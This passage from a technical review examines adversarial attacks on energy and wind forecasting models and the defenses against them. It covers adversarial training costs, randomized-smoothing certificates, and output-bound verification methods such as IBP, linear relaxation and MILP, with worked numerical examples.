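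All six models were vulnerable, and small changes could reverse trends, shift forecasts up or down, or make them drift. Zhang and colleagues suggest that sparse designs and pretraining on several tasks may help. This is only a reasonable lead for further work, because the six models also differ in size and training data. Their main attack tests keep the pretrained weights fixed, so the results don't show the drawbacks of hardening the models.

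An operator who uses a commercial model over the internet usually can't retrain it, but can check its inputs with a detector. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (Ma, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector that forecasts separately from different subsets of the input window, such as the odd and even hours, and raises an alarm when the forecasts disagree. The paper reports that this works well on three energy datasets. A false alarm rate of 1% would still mean about 88 false alarms a year for hourly forecasts.

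### When the clean cost is small

A small loss of accuracy on clean data doesn't always mean that adversarial training worked well. The wind-farm LSTM lost only 3% because the attack had little effect on it even before adversarial training. The solar model lost almost nothing, but 80% of its training images were clean and its robustness is uncertain. Adversarial training probably changed both models less than it changed the German CNN, which lost 19% and gained the most robustness.

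Adversarial training raises error on clean data more when it covers large changes to inputs that the forecast depends on heavily. This error rose by 13% to 14% for Xu and Teng's model, which has to handle the loss of all its weather data, and by almost 30% for Tang and colleagues' load forecaster, which was trained on fixed patterns of tampering.

Percentage increases in error can also mislead, because they depend on how accurate the model was to begin with. The German CNN's error rose by 0.98 points, which would have been an increase of less than 8% for the wind-farm LSTM, whose clean error was more than twice as large. For planning reserves, the extra error in megawatts matters more than the percentage increase.

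Adversarial training might lose less accuracy in the German case without giving up much protection. Mixing in clean maps, starting with a smaller radius, ruling out implausible differences between neighbouring points, and using more than four months of data could all help. These are guesses until someone tests them on the same data, but the small break-even rate leaves room to trade some robustness for accuracy.

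Because adversarial training can flatten peaks, a rise of 3% in yearly RMSE could also hide a much larger rise during storms or heatwaves.

Before hardening a forecaster, a developer can attack the undefended model and compare the shift in its forecast with the shift that the same change in weather would really cause. If the two are similar, as they seem to be for the wind-farm LSTM, adversarial training will probably do more harm than good. If the forecast shifts several times more than it should, it is worth training a defended version and calculating the break-even rate on a later year of data.

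## Randomized smoothing for forecasts

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many noisy copies of the input window and gives a certificate for a summary of the outputs, such as their mean or median. A small change to the window barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so it can't move the summary far. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it also works for a commercial model that the operator can't retrain.

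### One forecast hour, step by step

For a single hour of the forecast horizon, the operator does the following:

1. Choose a noise level σ in the units of the scaled inputs, a number of runs n, and an acceptable probability α that the certificate is wrong.
2. Make n copies of the input window and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading an attacker could alter.
3. Run the model on each copy and record its output for the hour.
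4. Issue the mean or median of the n outputs as the forecast.
5. Pick a radius R and compute how far any change of Euclidean length up to R could move that summary, with a margin for the finite number of runs.

Calendar inputs get no noise, because nobody can alter them. The noise will produce some impossible values in other inputs, such as negative sunlight. The software may clip these values, because the proof holds however the inputs are processed after the noise is added. For the same reason, Liu and colleagues could denoise the inputs before passing them to the model in *Fortifying Time Series*.

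The noise level has to stay fixed. If the operator sets it as a percentage of the received readings, an attacker who changes the readings also changes the noise, and the standard proofs no longer apply exactly. Using the logarithms of the readings avoids this, because a given percentage error then becomes a fixed amount.

The certificate covers only the smoothed forecast. The original model is as fragile as before, so the operator has to issue the smoothed forecast and measure that forecast's accuracy on clean data.

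### How far a probability can move

Most of the bounds below come from a single fact about Gaussian noise. Take any event that concerns the output, such as "the forecast is at most 40% of capacity", and let p be its probability over the noisy copies of the clean window. After a change of length R or less, the probability lies between

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + R/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. An event with a probability of 50% can move to anywhere between 16% and 84% when R = σ.

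The result comes from comparing two overlapping clouds, the noisy copies of the clean window and those of the altered window, whose centres lie R apart. The event corresponds to a region of possible windows, and an attacker gains most if that region has a flat edge at right angles to the line between the centres. Along that line each cloud is a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, so moving the centre by R shifts the edge by R/σ standard deviations relative to the centre. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022) give the proof in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* and credit it to earlier work on classifiers. The result holds for any model, and for the average of any output that always lies between 0 and 1.

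### Bounds for the mean and the median

If every output lies between a lowest value l and a highest value u, one can rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and the mean then behaves like a probability. The gap between Φ(a + R/σ) and Φ(a) is largest when a = −R/2σ, so the mean can shift by at most

(u − l) · (2Φ(R/2σ) − 1).

For a wind farm, the outputs range from zero to full capacity, and at R = σ the bound is 38% of capacity. Using the clean forecast can tighten it somewhat. For example, a smoothed forecast of 10% of capacity must stay between 1% and 39%. These limits are still far too wide for scheduling, because they have to hold even for a model whose every output is either zero or full capacity.

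The median gives much tighter results when the noisy outputs cluster together. Chiang and colleagues introduced median smoothing in 2020 to certify object detectors. *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) states that after any change to the input of length up to R, the median lies between the Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs for the clean input. At R = σ, these are the 16% and 84% quantiles.

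To prove the upper limit, let y be the Φ(R/σ) quantile of the noisy output, so that the output is at most y with probability at least Φ(R/σ). An attacker cannot lower that probability below Φ(R/σ − R/σ) = Φ(0) = 50%, so the attacked median is at most y. The lower limit follows in the same way.

Suppose a forecaster's noisy outputs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3% of capacity. The 84% quantile is then 3% of capacity above the median, so the median can move by at most 3% of capacity at radius R = σ. At other radii, the limit is 3% · R/σ.

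### The margin for a finite number of runs

The operator never sees the exact quantiles, only n sampled outputs. Sort them from smallest to largest and call the q-th one K_q. The probability that K_q is at or above the true p-quantile is the probability that fewer than q samples fall below that quantile:

Σ from i = 0 to q − 1 of C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The operator takes the smallest q for which this reaches 1 − α/2, and does the same at the lower end with the other half of α.

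With 1,000 runs and α = 0.001, the upper limit at R = σ is roughly the 880th value instead of the 842nd, which raises the bound from 3% of capacity to about 3.5%. With 10,000 runs, the bound is about 3.2%.

(In the version that Liu and colleagues print, the sum runs from 1 to q, probably by mistake. Used literally, it would make the largest sample a safe upper limit however few runs there were.)

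Larger radii need many more runs because their limits depend on rarer outputs. At R = 2.6σ, the upper limit is the 99.5% quantile. With fewer than about 1,630 runs, even the largest output isn't a safe limit at this confidence.

The mean's 38% bound doesn't depend on the sampled outputs, so it needs no margin for sampling error, but the forecast is only an estimate of the exact mean. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on sampling error for bounded outputs, gives ±6.2% of capacity for 1,000 runs and ±2.0% for 10,000. The sampled median also differs from the exact median, typically by about 0.12% of capacity in the example with 1,000 runs.

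### Using the variance and the slope

The mean bound is loose because it uses so little information about the outputs. Zhang and Frank add their variance C over the noisy clean copies. For any given noisy copy, let L be how many times likelier it would be if the attacker had altered the window. The shift in the mean is then the average of (output − mean) · (L − 1) over the noisy clean copies. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this average is at most √C times the standard deviation of L, so

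shift ≤ √C · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1).

With √C = 3% of capacity, the bound at R = σ is 3.9%. Zhang and Frank identify a model that reaches this bound, so the variance alone cannot give a tighter one. The model's output is a constant plus a multiple of L, so it stays near its average on almost every noisy copy and becomes extremely large on a few rare ones.

Real forecasters seldom behave like that, and the slope of the smoothed forecast helps to rule it out. Let G be the length of the slope, meaning how fast the smoothed forecast changes in its steepest direction. The bound becomes

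shift ≤ R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the response of a linear model with that slope. The second covers the variance that a linear response can't explain. One can estimate G from the same runs, without access to the model's gradients, by measuring how the outputs vary with the noise added to each reading.

Zhang and Frank tested the method on images and synthetic functions, not on forecasts. In their main experiment, a model predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. With a tolerance of 10°, they certified an average radius of 0.210 using the mean, variance, slope and output range, and 0.090 without the slope. When estimating age from photographs with a tolerance of six years, the radii were 2.15 with the slope and 1.65 without it.

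The statistical margins for C and G are weaker than those for the median because their confidence intervals are accurate only for large samples. Zhang and Frank acknowledge that the intervals aren't guaranteed to be valid at any finite n, but they consider the approximation very good from about 10,000 runs. In a check on 100 images of digits, PGD exceeded the tolerance inside the certified radius for two images, once at only 39% of that radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error and note that 2% is within the 5% failure rate they allowed. But an attack search finds only some of the false certificates, so the true rate could be higher.

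### The bounds compared on a week of readings

The table assumes normally distributed noisy outputs with a spread of 3% of capacity. The last column is for a window of 168 hourly readings, each of which may change by up to 0.05 standard deviations. As computed earlier, a Euclidean radius R of about 0.65 covers all such changes, and the noise level σ is 0.25, so R is 2.6 times σ. All figures assume an unlimited number of runs.

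| Bound | R = σ | R = 0.65, σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, outputs between 0 and 100% | 38% | 81% |
| Median | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Mean, variance only | 3.9% | 88% |
| Mean, variance and slope, exactly linear response | 3.0% | 7.8% |
| Mean, variance and slope, 90% of variance linear | 3.7% | 35% |

The variance bound is nearly as good as the median bound at R = σ but useless at R = 2.6σ, because it contains exp(R²/σ²), which is about 860 there. Adding the slope fixes this only if the model is almost perfectly linear across the noisy windows. When a linear response explains 90% of the variance, the remaining 10% still raises the bound to 35%. Zhang and Frank also numerically solve the version with a known output range, which should help most where the simple formula exceeds the physical limits of the outputs.

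The median bound grows slowly here because it uses the full distribution of outputs, and a normal distribution has thin tails. If a forecaster gave very different values in 1% of runs, the 99.5% quantile would be one of those values and the median bound would be large too.

A cap on each reading suits smoothing badly over a long window. The cap ε translates into a radius of ε√n for n readings (the same conversion appears in the clustered-smoothing paper discussed below), while the noise on each reading stays at σ. Longer windows therefore make R/σ larger even though no single reading may change by more:

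| Readings in the window | R/σ | Median bound | Variance-only bound | Fewest runs for the median bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 0.98 | 2.9% | 3.8% | About 43 |
| 168 | 2.6 | 7.8% | 88% | About 1,630 |
| 720 | 5.4 | 16% | Far above 100% | About 190 million |

The last column gives the minimum number of runs needed for the largest output to be a safe upper limit, with α = 0.001. A bound based on the single largest output is also loose. For the week-long window, it would be around 10% of capacity, and 10,000 runs would lower it to about 8.4%.

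For the German wind maps, the radius that covers every allowed change is about 31 standard deviations. Making σ that large would add noise of roughly 100 m/s to every wind speed, leaving no usable weather information in the maps.

Raising σ reduces R/σ but also increases the spread of the outputs, which is proportional to σ for a linear forecaster. If σ rises from 0.25 to 0.65 in the week-long example, the spread grows from 3% to 7.8%, and the median bound stays at 7.8%. That figure is the exact worst case for a linear model under a Euclidean limit, and smoothing can't improve it. The extra noise does lower the variance-only bound, from 88% to about 10%. Otherwise, smoothing helps only where the model responds unevenly, with steep slopes in some places that the noise can average out.

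The defender can tighten the bounds more by narrowing the perturbation set. If an attacker can alter at most 42 of the 168 readings, the radius is 0.32, the median bound falls to 3.9% and the variance-only bound to 6.3%. These bounds hold whichever readings the attacker picks. Shortening the window or replacing old hourly readings with daily averages would also reduce the radius.

### Trimmed averages and acceptance regions

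The mean uses every output, but a single extreme one can distort it, while the median ignores most of the information in the outputs. Rekavandi and co-authors proposed a compromise that sorts the N outputs, discards a fraction γ at each end, and averages the rest. With γ = 0 this is the mean, and as γ approaches one half it becomes the median. *Clustered Randomized Smoothing for Stochastic Prediction Functions* (Figueiredo, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2026) describes this method and builds on it.

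The certificate starts from an acceptance region, a range of forecasts that the operator could live with. Let p be the probability that one noisy output falls inside the range when the window is clean. By the fact about Gaussian noise, this probability is at least p′ = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − R/σ) under attack. The trimmed average is certain to lie inside the range if no more than γN outputs fall outside it, because trimming then removes any stray values. The probability of that is at least

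Σ from j = N − γN to N of C(N, j) · p′ʲ · (1 − p′)ᴺ⁻ʲ,

with γN rounded down to a whole number.

If the forecaster with a spread of 3% of capacity may be off by up to 5 percentage points from its central forecast, about 90% of its noisy outputs are acceptable on clean data, and at least 62% remain so under attack at R = σ. With 100 runs and no trimming, the guarantee requires all 100 outputs to fall inside this range, which makes it worthless. Trimming 45% from each end raises the guaranteed probability that the final forecast stays in the range to about 94%, and with 1,000 runs it exceeds 99.99%. In practice, the operator also has to estimate p from a separate batch of runs and use a cautious lower limit for it.

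In this example the acceptance-region bound stops working at about R = 1.3σ, where p′ falls to one half, while the median bound keeps the forecast within 5 points up to R = 1.67σ. The acceptance-region bound certifies a smaller radius because it uses only whether each output is inside the range, not how far outside it is or on which side. Zhang and Frank make a similar criticism. They also object that these certificates centre the range on the original model's output, although the operator issues the smoothed forecast.

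In Zhang and Frank's experiments, trimmed averages certified an average radius of 0.120 on the rotated digits and 0.82 on the age photographs, well below the best results from their own method, 0.210 and 2.15. On the digits, however, trimmed averages did better than the bound that used the variance and output range without the slope. The comparison isn't exact because they set both methods to 0.9, which for trimmed averages is the probability that a forecast stays in the range, but for their own method is the confidence that the whole certificate is correct.

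### Forecasts with more than one likely outcome

Averaging can be misleading when the noisy forecasts fall into separate groups. Wind turbines, for example, shut down in very strong wind. If the expected wind is close to that limit, 60% of the noisy copies might give a forecast near full capacity and 40% a forecast near zero. The mean is then about 60% of capacity, which is one of the least likely outcomes. The median is near full capacity and doesn't reflect the risk of a shutdown. An attacker who raises the share of low forecasts from 40% to just over 50% can make the median drop almost to zero.

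Figueiredo and colleagues sort the noisy outputs into clusters with any standard clustering method, take a trimmed average within each cluster, and give each average a weight equal to its cluster's share of the runs. The wind farm's forecast would then be "near full capacity with probability 60%, near zero with probability 40%". This is more useful for planning reserves, as long as the scheduling software can handle several scenarios.

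Their certificate is a lower bound on the probability that the result falls inside one of several ranges, one per cluster, for every input change of length up to R. It must account for attackers who push outputs out of the ranges or move them from one cluster to another. The exact bound is hard to calculate with several clusters, so they solve a linear programme that gives a slightly lower but still valid one. They note that the guarantee can weaken as the number of clusters grows. The boundaries between clusters must also stay fixed for all the windows that a certificate covers, which is awkward in live use if the software chooses new boundaries for each window it receives.

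The tests are on driving and drone control. In one simulation with two gaps between obstacles, the original drone controller crashed in 36 of 100 flights. Trimmed averaging steered between the two routes and crashed in 41, while the clustered version crashed in 10. On the driving data, clustering reduced the distance between the smoothed predictions and the original model's noisy outputs by 27%. The abstract describes this as distance to the true distribution, but the experiment doesn't compare the predictions with what drivers did. None of this evidence comes from energy studies, and most load forecasts probably have a single group of outputs anyway.

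### Probabilistic forecasts

Many operators want a model to produce a range of possible outcomes, not just one number. Yoon and colleagues smooth such a forecaster by adding fresh noise to the input window before each random draw from the model and treating all the draws together as the forecast distribution.

To measure how far an attack moves that distribution, they use the 1-Wasserstein distance, which is the average gap between matching quantiles:

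W₁ = ∫ from 0 to 1 of |clean u-quantile − attacked u-quantile| du.

If every quantile of a load forecast rises by 100 MW, W₁ is 100 MW. Their main theorem limits how fast W₁ can grow per unit of input change:

(1/σ) · ∫ φ(Φ⁻¹(F(r))) dr,

where φ is the standard normal density and F(r) is the probability that the smoothed forecast is at most r. For a normal distribution with spread s, the integral is simply s, so the rate is s/σ. With a spread of 3% and R = σ this suggests a limit of 3% of capacity, the same as for the median.

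The theorem holds only as the change shrinks to zero, so it gives a slope rather than a certificate for a given radius. Yoon and colleagues also prove that some constant works for changes of any size, but the constant in their proof is very large. With 96 noisy readings and outputs between zero and full capacity, the resulting bound on the shift at R = σ is almost ten times capacity, though they mention a way to tighten it. They present the existence of certificates as an advantage of the smoothed models but report no numerical certificate for any dataset.

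An operator can get usable numbers from the percentile version of the median bound. Liu and colleagues use this version for anomaly scores, and it also holds for models with random outputs. At R = σ, the attacked 90% quantile lies between the clean 61% and 98.9% quantiles. Applying the bound to every quantile and averaging the results also limits W₁ for any radius. In the normal example, this confirms the 3%. The drawback is that s includes the forecast's own uncertainty as well as its response to the noise. If the model always predicts a spread of 6% and the noise adds another 3%, the total is 6.7%, and so is the bound at R = σ, even though the attacker can influence only the 3% part.

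For forecasts of d series at once, Liu and colleagues prove that any cumulative probability changes by at most √d · R/σ. With ten series, this bound exceeds 1 once R passes 0.32σ, which makes it uninformative because a probability cannot change by more than 1. The general bound for Gaussian noise is 2Φ(R/(2σ)) − 1 for any number of series, or 0.38 at R = σ, so it is the better choice.

### What smoothing did to DeepAR

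Yoon and colleagues tested DeepAR, a recurrent network that forecasts by sampling future paths, on electricity use, road traffic, exchange rates and a mixed set of daily series. They multiplied each reading by one plus random noise and used 100 paths per forecast. The attack size is the Euclidean length of the relative changes, so a size of 0.4 allows a 40% change in one reading or about 4% in each of 96 readings. The table gives the total absolute error for the next hour as a share of the total true value, averaged over ten training runs.

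| Data and attack size | Ordinary | Smoothed | Noise in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, none | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.069 | 0.065 |
| Electricity, 0.4 | 0.320 | 0.320 | 0.165 | 0.161 |
| Electricity, 1.0 | 0.555 | 0.558 | 0.402 | 0.403 |
| Traffic, none | 0.146 | 0.196 | 0.149 | 0.186 |
| Traffic, 0.4 | 0.342 | 0.321 | 0.265 | 0.278 |
| Traffic, 1.0 | 0.561 | 0.489 | 0.548 | 0.520 |

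On electricity data, smoothing made almost no difference under attack, while training on noisy data cut the error by almost half at an attack size of 0.4. The smoothing noise was only 0.1 for electricity, compared with 0.5 for the other datasets. At that noise level, with 100 paths and α = 0.001, the median bound could certify a radius of at most about 0.145. The smallest attack tested was 0.2, so none of these electricity results could have been certified, however the model behaved.

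On traffic data, smoothing with the larger noise reduced the damage from strong attacks but raised the clean error by about a third. Yoon and colleagues say the loss in accuracy at small attack sizes may be slight, which fits the electricity data better than the traffic data.

Training with noise often improved accuracy on clean data, which was unexpected. Averaged over the full 24 hours, error on clean electricity data fell from 0.075 to 0.067, and error on the traffic and exchange-rate data fell too. The electricity gain is plausible but smaller than the standard deviation between runs of the ordinary models, which was 0.010. For the next step alone, clean error rose from 0.008 to 0.013 on the exchange-rate data and from 0.018 to 0.027 on the daily data. One suggested explanation for the improvements is that the training procedure adds noise to both the inputs and the values the model has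 to predict, and both may help it generalize.

Liu and colleagues found little extra benefit from smoothing a model already trained on noise. With all nine other series under attack, smoothing lowered the quantile loss on electricity from 0.841 to 0.833 but raised it on traffic from 0.406 to 0.424. A developer who wants lower error under attack should probably start with noise or adversarial training, and add smoothing only if they also need a certificate.

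### The cost in model runs

Smoothing runs the model many times for every live forecast, whereas adversarial training adds computation only during training. Each run covers every hour of the horizon, so a 24-hour forecast doesn't need 24 times as many runs, although a guarantee for all the hours together needs a stricter margin. At 10 milliseconds per run, 1,000 runs take 10 seconds, which is fast enough for an hourly forecast. A large pretrained model that takes half a second per run would need more than eight minutes. Figueiredo and colleagues list the repeated runs as a limitation for models that need a lot of computation.

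Testing takes longer, because a year of hourly windows with 1,000 runs each requires almost 9 million runs. Without parallel computing, that would take about a day for the fast model and 51 days for the slow one. Certifying a random sample of a few hundred windows, spread over all seasons and including the hours of highest load, would give a reasonable estimate for the year in a small fraction of that time.

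### Blurred peaks and ramps

Noise hides detail in the inputs, often starting with the details a forecaster needs most. Suppose load rises by 500 MW in an hour, and hourly load has a standard deviation of 800 MW. With σ = 0.65, the noise is about 520 MW in each reading and about 735 MW in the difference between two successive readings. Those two readings are then not enough to determine whether the morning ramp has started. With σ = 0.25, the noise in the difference is about 280 MW, so the ramp is visible but uncertain.

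Averaging also smooths bends in the model's response. In the air-conditioning example, load is flat up to 20 °C and rises by 60 MW for each degree above it. At exactly 20 °C, temperature noise of 2 °C raises the mean forecast by 48 MW, because only the warmer copies change the forecast. At 25 °C the effect is negligible. For a wind farm whose output rises by 11% of capacity per m/s until it reaches full output at 12 m/s, noise of 2 m/s lowers the mean forecast at 12 m/s by about 9% of capacity.

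The median avoids both errors because the output in each example moves in only one direction as the single input rises. It does worse when a peak depends on several inputs together. For example, a model might add 500 MW for a heatwave only if each of the last three days was above 30 °C. If noise leaves each reading above that threshold with a probability of 75%, all three stay above it in only 42% of runs. The median therefore leaves out the entire 500 MW, while the mean includes 211 MW of it.

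Training the model on noisy inputs can reduce the blurring, because the model learns to combine many readings instead of relying on any one of them. On the traffic data, training with noise of 0.1 lowered the clean error of a model smoothed with noise of 0.5 from 0.196 to 0.186. The ordinary model's error was still well below that, at 0.146. A denoising step could help in the same way without retraining the forecaster.

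A developer can choose σ by smoothing the model at several noise levels and comparing the sum of the clean error and the certified shift at the radius of interest. This sum is an upper bound on the average error under attack. More noise reduces the certified shift, but too much makes the clean error large.

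## Computing output bounds for feedforward and convolutional forecasters

Randomized smoothing certifies an averaged forecast and leaves a small chance that the certificate is wrong. An operator who has the network's weights can instead bound the original forecast without noise or sampling, by computing two numbers that enclose every forecast the perturbation set can produce. This approach works well with caps on individual readings because each reading can start as a range, without converting the caps to a Euclidean radius. Calendar inputs start as single values.

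Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the three methods for computing output bounds, but its bounds are the loosest. Linear relaxation takes more computation and gives tighter bounds, and mixed-integer linear programming (MILP) gives the exact output range if the solver finishes.

### A network small enough to work by hand

Suppose a forecaster has two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.5, and each may be wrong by up to 0.05. It has two ReLU units and one output:

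h₁ = max(0, z₁), where z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 0.2

h₂ = max(0, z₂), where z₂ = −x₁ + x₂ + 0.1

forecast = 0.8h₁ − 0.6h₂ + 0.1

On the clean inputs, h₁ is 0.65 and h₂ is 0, so the forecast is 0.62. If 1 stands for 10,000 MW, the forecast is 6,200 MW. If the inputs are past loads on the same scale, each can be off by 500 MW. This is far too much for a real perturbation set, but it keeps the arithmetic readable.

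### Interval bound propagation

IBP carries one lower and one upper limit per unit through the network. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store each range as a centre μ and a radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

new centre = Wμ + b, new radius = |W|r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A function that never decreases, such as the ReLU, is even easier, because one can apply it to the two limits directly.

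In the example, z₁ has centre 0.65 and radius 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075, so it lies between 0.575 and 0.725. The whole range is positive, so h₁ has the same range. z₂ has centre 0 and radius 0.1, so it runs from −0.1 to 0.1 and h₂ runs from 0 to 0.1. The forecast is lowest when h₁ is low and h₂ is high:

lowest: 0.8 · 0.575 − 0.6 · 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.50

highest: 0.8 · 0.725 − 0.6 · 0 + 0.1 = 0.68

IBP therefore proves that the forecast stays between 5,000 and 6,800 MW. The lower limit is lower than it needs to be because IBP treats the two units as independent and so combines values that can't occur together. h₁ falls to 0.575 only if x₂ is 0.45, but h₂ rises to 0.1 only if x₂ is 0.55.

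This error compounds with depth. For example, one layer might compute the sum and difference of two readings, each uncertain by ±50 MW, and the next might add these and halve the result to recover the first reading. If constants keep every ReLU active, IBP gives ±100 MW for both the sum and the difference, and also for the recovered reading, which is twice the correct figure. After five such pairs of layers, the bound is ±1,600 MW for a number that can still vary by only ±50 MW. In general, when all the units are active, the true radius depends on the absolute values of the entries in the product of all the weight matrices, |W₃W₂W₁| for three layers. IBP uses |W₃||W₂||W₁| instead, so positive and negative effects never cancel.

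Gowal and colleagues acknowledge that IBP's bounds can be quite weak for a general network. IBP is attractive because it is fast, taking about as much computation as running the network twice.

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation encloses each unit between two linear functions. These bounds preserve the units' dependence on shared inputs, so effects with opposite signs can cancel. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) describes the form used by CROWN, a widely used family of methods. CROWN works backwards from the output, replacing each layer's values with linear bounds in terms of the previous layer, until the bounds depend only on the inputs.

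A ReLU whose input range lies entirely above zero passes its input through unchanged, and one whose range lies entirely below zero always gives zero. Both are already linear. Only an undecided unit, whose range [l, u] contains zero, needs an approximation:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the example h₁ equals z₁ exactly. For h₂, l is −0.1 and u is 0.1, so the upper line is 0.5z₂ + 0.05. The forecast subtracts h₂, so a lower bound on the forecast uses this upper line:

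forecast ≥ 0.8z₁ − 0.6(0.5z₂ + 0.05) + 0.1 = 1.1x₁ + 0.1x₂ − 0.12.

This leaves a linear forecast like the one in the first section. Its value at the clean inputs is 0.59, and it can fall by at most (1.1 + 0.1) · 0.05 = 0.06. The forecast therefore can't drop below 0.53, or 5,300 MW.

The upper bound uses the lower line αz₂. With α = 0, the bound is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.06, which reaches at most 0.68. With α = 1, the maximum would be 0.70. Every α gives a valid bound, but a poor choice makes it looser. Verifiers adjust α by repeated gradient steps, as Chevalier, Starkenburg and Dvijotham (2024) explain in *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification*.

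No choice of lines can raise the lower limit above 0.53, because at x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.45 the upper line allows h₂ to be 0.05, even though z₂ and the real h₂ are both zero. Chevalier and co-authors refer to a "convex relaxation barrier", meaning that even a tight relaxation of every unit may not settle a question.

Linear relaxation also needs the input range [l, u] of every ReLU before it can draw the lines. For the first layer, IBP's ranges are exact. For later layers, the verifier can run the same backward calculation on each unit as if it were the network's output, which accounts for most of the extra computation.

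### Splitting into cases

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem at an undecided unit. In the example there is only one:

- If z₂ ≤ 0, then h₂ = 0 and the forecast is 0.8x₁ + 0.4x₂ − 0.06, which is at least 0.56.
- If z₂ ≥ 0, then h₂ = z₂ and the forecast is 1.4x₁ − 0.2x₂ − 0.12, which is at least 0.54.

Every allowed input belongs to one of these cases, so the forecast never drops below 0.54, or 5,400 MW. The inputs x₁ = 0.55 and x₂ = 0.55 give that value, so it is the true minimum.

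The maximum is 0.68, reached at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.55. The formula for z₂ ≥ 0 gives a higher value, 0.70, at x₁ = 0.65 and x₂ = 0.45, but z₂ is −0.1 there, so the formula doesn't apply. Good verifiers exclude such inputs by keeping z₂ ≥ 0 as a constraint.

In a larger network, one split leaves many other units undecided. The verifier computes new linear bounds for both cases, drops any case in which the bound is already good enough, and splits the rest again. The number of cases can double with each undecided unit, though the verifier can usually drop many of them early. The choice of which unit to split first matters a lot, so the verifier estimates how much each split would improve the bound. If time runs out, the weakest bound among the remaining cases is still a valid certificate.

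### Exact answers from MILP

MILP describes the same cases with a yes-or-no variable v for each undecided ReLU. For h₂ the conditions are

h₂ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ z₂, h₂ ≤ 0.1v, h₂ ≤ z₂ + 0.1(1 − v), with v equal to 0 or 1.

If v = 0, the first and third conditions force h₂ to be zero. If v = 1, the second and fourth force it to equal z₂. An optimization program then finds the lowest and highest forecasts that satisfy all the conditions, which are again 5,400 and 6,800 MW.

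If v could be a fraction, adding the last two conditions would give h₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.05, the upper line from the linear relaxation. MILP solvers typically start from this relaxed problem and then split on v, so they also use branch and bound. They solve a full linear program for each case, which takes longer than computing the bounds used in specialized verifiers.

The two 0.1s come from the range of z₂. The range must be wide enough that the conditions can't exclude the true worst case, but making it much too wide would slow the search. Xu and Teng use MILP in their adversarial training and get these ranges from IBP. Solving each problem for their 70-unit load network took about 50 milliseconds on average. For image networks with thousands of units, Gowal and colleagues allowed ten minutes per image and used a looser linear program instead when time ran out.

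| Method | Lowest forecast (MW) | Highest forecast (MW) | Largest shift from 6,200 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 5,000 | 6,800 | 1,200 |
| Linear relaxation | 5,300 | 6,800 | 900 |
| Branch and bound, or MILP | 5,400 | 6,800 | 800 |

### Convolution, pooling and weather maps

A convolution is a linear layer that reuses a few weights at many positions, so all three methods handle it without new rules. IBP applies the filter to the centres and the filter's absolute values to the radii. For example, a filter that subtracts one wind speed from its neighbour turns two errors of ±0.5 m/s into one of ±1 m/s. Average pooling is also linear, as is batch normalization after training.

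Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small patch. IBP takes the largest of the lower limits and the largest of the upper limits, so ranges of 7–8 and 7.5–9 m/s give 7.5–9 m/s. The other methods can use

max(a, b) = b + max(0, a − b),

which turns pooling over four values into three extra ReLUs. These may be undecided as well, so a developer who plans to certify a network should probably prefer average pooling.

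Weather-map inputs make the bound computation much larger. A 100 × 85 map has 8,500 grid points, and the German wind CNN of Heinrich and colleagues reads five such maps, or 42,500 inputs. Suppose a CNN applies 32 filters at every grid point, so each layer has 272,000 units. IBP still takes only about as much computation as two runs of the network. In linear relaxation, storing one bound for every second-layer unit, with a coefficient for each input, would take about 46 GB in total, and the verifier needs both lower and upper bounds.

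Convolution reduces the memory needed to store coefficients, because each unit depends on only part of the map. With 3 × 3 filters, a second-layer unit depends on a 5 × 5 patch, or 125 inputs across the five maps, and storing coefficients for only those inputs takes about 136 MB. The saving shrinks in later layers, where each unit depends on more of the map. A practical compromise is to use IBP for the early layers and linear relaxation for the last few.

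Exact methods fare worst because each layer would add 13,600 binary variables if 5% of the units were undecided. Averaging the input maps onto a coarser grid would help all three methods, provided the forecasts remain accurate enough.

### What current verifiers can handle

An annual competition tests verifiers on a common set of problems. Each problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a claim about the output that the verifier must prove or refute within a time limit. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the latest results in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track.

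The table shows the best result in five groups of problems. The time limits are averages per problem.

| Network | Inputs | Time limit | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400–800 | About 350 s | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Optimal power flow | 22–402 | 600 s | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| Small photographs (TinyImageNet) | 9,408 | 100 s | 139 | 39 | 22 |
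| Large photographs (VGGNet-16) | 150,528 | 20 min | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The collision-avoidance networks have 300 units each. When researchers first studied them, verification took from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 problems, often in a few seconds each.

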